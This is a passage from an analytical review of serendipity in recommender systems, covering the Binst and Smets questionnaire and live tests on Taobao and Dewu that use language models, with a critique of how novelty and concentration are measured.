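| Taste-reincarnation | A renewed connection with a past interest | No, it could be a hit from their childhood |
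| Relevant but difficult to find | Something useful that they would have struggled to find without the system | Often, but the user's own difficulty is what counts |

Even a "hidden gem" need not be obscure, because the questionnaire defines it as something interesting that the user didn't know about or had overlooked. One man said he had found hidden gems among places to eat and drink on Instagram, but could easily have found such things on YouTube. To study the long tail, researchers would have to combine people's answers with counts of how many others had consumed each item.

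Binst and Smets tested the wording of the questionnaire in 27 interviews, in three rounds of nine. People first browsed an app they knew, such as TikTok or Spotify, then filled in the questionnaire while explaining how they understood its statements. After each round, the researchers rewrote statements that had confused people. For example, they dropped the word "novel" because some people didn't understand it.

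Researchers choose only the scales they need. A person counts as having experienced taste-broadening serendipity if they at least somewhat agree with one statement about the content being unusual, one about it being intriguing, and one about the encounter being fortuitous. The last condition is easy to meet because any one of ten statements is enough. One of them is "something I did not specifically search for during this session", which is true of almost everything in a social media feed, so the result there will depend mostly on the other two conditions.

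The interviews are good evidence that people understand most of the statements, but not that the scores are accurate or useful. Larger studies would need to check whether people give similar answers when asked again, and whether the scores distinguish between recommender systems and predict what people consume later. Binst and Smets also changed some statements after the last round, so part of the final wording is untested. They advise researchers to adapt the statements to each study and try them out first, but adapting them could make results harder to compare across studies.

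The questionnaire could still give serendipity formulas a fairer test than the Taobao survey did. Binst and Smets point out that a single question about pleasant surprises combines different experiences, so a low correlation might reflect the question as much as the formula. They suggest comparing distance from a user's history with answers to the statements about unusual and intriguing content. The score by Ge and colleagues, which excludes whatever a simple method would recommend, might instead predict whether people consider items useful and hard to find.

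### A language model on Taobao's home page

Live tests measure what people do with recommendations rather than what they say about them in surveys. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test of a serendipity system on Taobao's home page. A language model condenses each shopper's long history into a short profile. A second, much smaller model then writes the title of a product the shopper might not expect but would like, and search software finds matching products in the catalogue. The models are too slow to run while a page loads, so Taobao prepares the suggestions in advance and keeps them for up to a day.

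Xi and colleagues ran a two-week test against Taobao's earlier serendipity system and a four-month test against a small group of users with no serendipity features. The tests counted a product as serendipitous if its category, brand or seller had not appeared in the shopper's recommendations on the last ten days the shopper visited. "Unfamiliar" is a more accurate word for such products, since the rule doesn't measure whether anyone was pleasantly surprised.

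| | Two weeks | Four months |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar products as a share of those shown | +5.7 points | +17.4 points |
| Clicks on unfamiliar products | +30% | +820% |
| Purchases of unfamiliar products | +28% | +970% |
| All purchases | −0.7% | +1.0% |
| Users who scrolled through more than 200 products | +0.1% | +3.0% |

In the two-week test, unfamiliar products rose from 18.3 to 24.0 percent of the products shown, an increase of 31 percent. Clicks on them rose by almost the same proportion. The new system therefore got more clicks on unfamiliar products by showing more of them, not by choosing ones that people were more likely to click. Even so, the result shows that shoppers will follow a substantial change in what they see. At Netflix, viewing changed much less than recommendations did.

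The system seems to have changed what people bought much more than how much they bought. Over four months, purchases of unfamiliar products rose more than tenfold, while total purchases rose by 1 percent. Unless unfamiliar products made up only about 0.1 percent of purchases at the start, most of the additional purchases of them must have replaced purchases of more familiar products.

The four-month test tested a collection of changes together against none of them, so it can't show how much the language models contributed. Xi and colleagues treat the increase in scrolling as a sign that people enjoyed the recommendations more, but it could also mean that some people had to look further to find what they wanted. Return visits would be better evidence, but the reported results don't include them.

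The ten-day window is also short, so a shopper who bought running shoes a month ago could count as discovering something new when Taobao shows them running shoes again. To find out whether habits had broadened, the researchers would need to count the new categories shoppers kept buying from after the first purchase.

### New interests on Dewu

A test on Dewu, another Chinese shopping app, had smaller effects. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to extend people's known interests to related ones. For a random 10 percent of users, it inferred up to 16 further interests from their searches over the past 30 days and found 40 items for each. Dewu then combined these with candidates from its ordinary recommender system.

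People saw more that was new to them, but the overall variety and how often they clicked changed little. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6 and 4.9 percent, while two measures of diversity rose by about 0.2 percent and the click-through rate by 0.07 percent.

The researchers also argue that the benefit spread to Dewu's ordinary recommendations. When someone responds to an item outside their usual interests, the response becomes training data, so the rest of the system can recommend similar items. This feedback loop can strengthen new interests as well as old ones. But the system started from people's own searches, so some of these interests may have been developing already.

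### Did consumption spread across more products?

Neither set of results includes the Gini coefficient, the HHI or any other measure of how evenly clicks or purchases were spread across products. The tests therefore can't show whether serendipitous recommendations made overall consumption more or less concentrated.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers who have never looked at kitchen appliances each click on one. If they all click on the same bestselling air fryer, the HHI of those clicks is 1. If each clicks on a different appliance, the HHI is 0.001. Taobao's measure would count 1,000 clicks on unfamiliar products in both cases.

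Some features could push the Taobao system towards the first outcome. The earlier serendipity system already used trending topics, and some of the new model's training data came from suggestions that considered outside trends. A trending product can be unfamiliar to each of the many people who see it. Xi and colleagues also found that their model gave rather similar suggestions after its first stage of training, though a second stage made them more varied.

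Taobao could settle the question with data it already has. It would need to compare how purchases were spread across individual products for users with and without the new system. The two groups should be the same size, because a smaller group's purchases look more concentrated. Ranking the products by their sales before the test would also show whether the unfamiliar purchases came from the tail or from hits that the shoppers had not yet seen.
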